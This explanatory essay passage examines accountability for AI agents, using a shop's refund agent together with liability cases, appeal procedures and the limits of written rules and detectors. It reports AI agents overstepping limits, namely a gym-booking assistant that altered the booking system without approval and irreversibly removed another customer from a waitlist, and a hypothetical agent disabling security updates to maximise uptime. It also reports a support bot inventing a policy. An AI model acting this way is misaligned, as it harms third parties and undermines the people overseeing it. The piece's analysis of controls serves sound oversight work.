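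Suppose the agent again confuses item prices with order totals. The payment software compares each refund with the price paid for the item and rejects the wrong ones. If that comparison used the wrong price too, the first batch would average 90 dollars instead of 30. That is above the 45-dollar threshold, so payments would stop and the manager would get a call before any money was sent.

The threshold would rarely cause a false alarm. If individual refunds have a standard deviation of 25 dollars, the average of 200 refunds has a standard deviation of only about 1.80 dollars. But if the agent made the same mistake on just one refund in ten, the average would rise only to 36 dollars, and the threshold would miss it. The shop would overpay about 1,200 dollars per batch, and only the comparison with item prices could catch the error.

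### Who answers for harm that nobody approved

Courts have so far held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*.

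The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had called the clinic's two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claim, though the judgment was not yet final when *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) described it. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026).

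California legislators have moved in the same direction. Since 1 January 2026, the state's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm, PYMNTS reports. The shop couldn't avoid liability through its contract with the agent's supplier either, because such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators.

A revised EU directive makes producers strictly liable for defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. Strict liability means the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, so it would help a patient more than a customer who was charged twice.

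Both court decisions concern false statements, and a deleted database or a wrong payment may raise other questions. California's law removes one defence, but a claimant still has to prove the rest of her case. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues more generally that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would then be responsible for an AI agent's work much as it is for an employee's.

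The market access rule makes a company responsible for its controls as well as for the harm. The SEC penalised Knight for lacking limits and procedures, without having to find a person who had approved the trades. A rule like this lets a regulator act before anything goes wrong. The shop's specification names an owner for a different reason, so that staff know who has to fix the fault. Customers would normally still sue the shop.

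### How an affected person can contest a decision

Legal responsibility is of little use to a customer who can't find out what happened. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company can have a complete technical record while the person affected has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. They treat accountability as a procedure in which someone can question a decision, judge it and require a remedy, and a log only provides evidence for that procedure.

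Suppose the shop wants 60 dollars back from a customer because it believes the agent overpaid her. A fair procedure could work like this:

1. The shop sends her the amount, the reason, a reference number and the name of the department responsible.
2. She has 14 days to object, and the shop takes no money during that time.
3. A clerk with access to the log looks at her case and has the authority to cancel the claim.
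4. If the clerk rejects her objection, the shop gives reasons and explains where she can complain next.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires something similar for some decisions. It restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, it must let the person have a human intervene, give her side and contest the result. Automatically refusing a loan would qualify more easily than refusing a 60-dollar claim, so the shop may need to offer an appeal without being legally required to.

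### What written rules miss

Critics of written specifications point out that an agent with 20 tools can combine them in about 10 trillion different ten-step sequences, before counting different inputs. Kaptein and colleagues add that the same agent may take different steps each time it does a task, so there is no single behaviour to check beforehand. Blocking one route can also push the agent onto another that nobody anticipated. Kaptein and colleagues favour written policies but accept that a person who sees the context can exercise judgement "that no policy function can replicate".

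A stated purpose can also mislead an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates because they require a restart.

In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user in Australia changed the booking system without approval so that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries can make such actions more likely. A rule against changing other people's bookings would have prevented the harm to the other customer, but few users would think to write one. The gym was better placed to enforce such a rule, since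 its software could have refused the change.

The objection is harder to answer when the agent does exactly what its specification allows. Suppose 11 of the shop's 4,000 weekend returns are phone chargers, and each customer wrote that the charger got hot or smelled of burning. The agent correctly refunds all 11. A clerk who read the notes would have stopped the shop from selling any more chargers.

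### Refusing what is unlisted and passing on what is unusual

Defenders of specifications reply that the shop can list the few actions it permits, rather than every possible one, refuse the rest and send unusual cases to a person. This deals with much of the first objection. In April 2025 a support bot at the software company Cursor told a developer about a one-device limit that did not exist. An agent that could only send standard messages could not have invented that policy.

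The restriction also makes the agent less useful, because the agent could not have answered most other questions either. If the shop's specification covers 85% of its 4,000 returns, clerks must handle the other 600. At three minutes each, this takes 30 hours, compared with 67 hours to approve every refund. Extending the specification to 95% of returns would cut the work to ten hours, but the added cases would be less ordinary, and a written rule is more likely to be wrong about them.

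The second part of the reply depends on something recognising the unusual cases. Suppose that 1% of the 4,000 returns need a person's judgement, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Clerks would receive 234 cases, of which 36 needed their judgement, and the agent would handle the other four unusual cases alone. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false alarms with real problems in this way. Missing four cases is tolerable if each costs 60 dollars, but not if each is a patient whose record omits an allergy.

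An agent may not reliably recognise when it should ask a person. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to make agents stop and ask when the agents are uncertain. They also note that developers typically train language models to give answers that people rate highly, not to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. An agent that is confident in a wrong answer will not ask. The models that followed explicit rules almost perfectly in tests faced only cases that the rules clearly settled, so those results don't show whether the models can recognise unclear cases.

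Companies can detect unusual totals much more reliably than unusual meanings. Knight could have counted the orders going into and out of its router, and the shop can compare refunds with scanned returns. Such checks work if the harm can be counted and there is still time to stop it. Refunds that the shop holds until the next working day meet both conditions, but an email that reveals a customer's illness meets neither.

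A specification can also be useful without matching an ideal reviewer. Human reviewers tire and miss many dangerous actions, while a payment limit applies to the 4,000th refund just as it did to the first. Written limits are probably better than routine human approval for controlling amounts, targets and speed, but human reviewers are better at noticing something like the chargers.

The shop can improve its rules by studying the cases that the agent passes to clerks, but these are only the cases that the system already treats as unusual. To find other problems, someone has to read ordinary cases too. If a clerk reads 100 of the 4,000 returns at random, she has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the 11 notes about chargers, and a single note might not worry her. Once somebody has thought of the danger, the shop could have software search every note for words such as "hot" and "burning".
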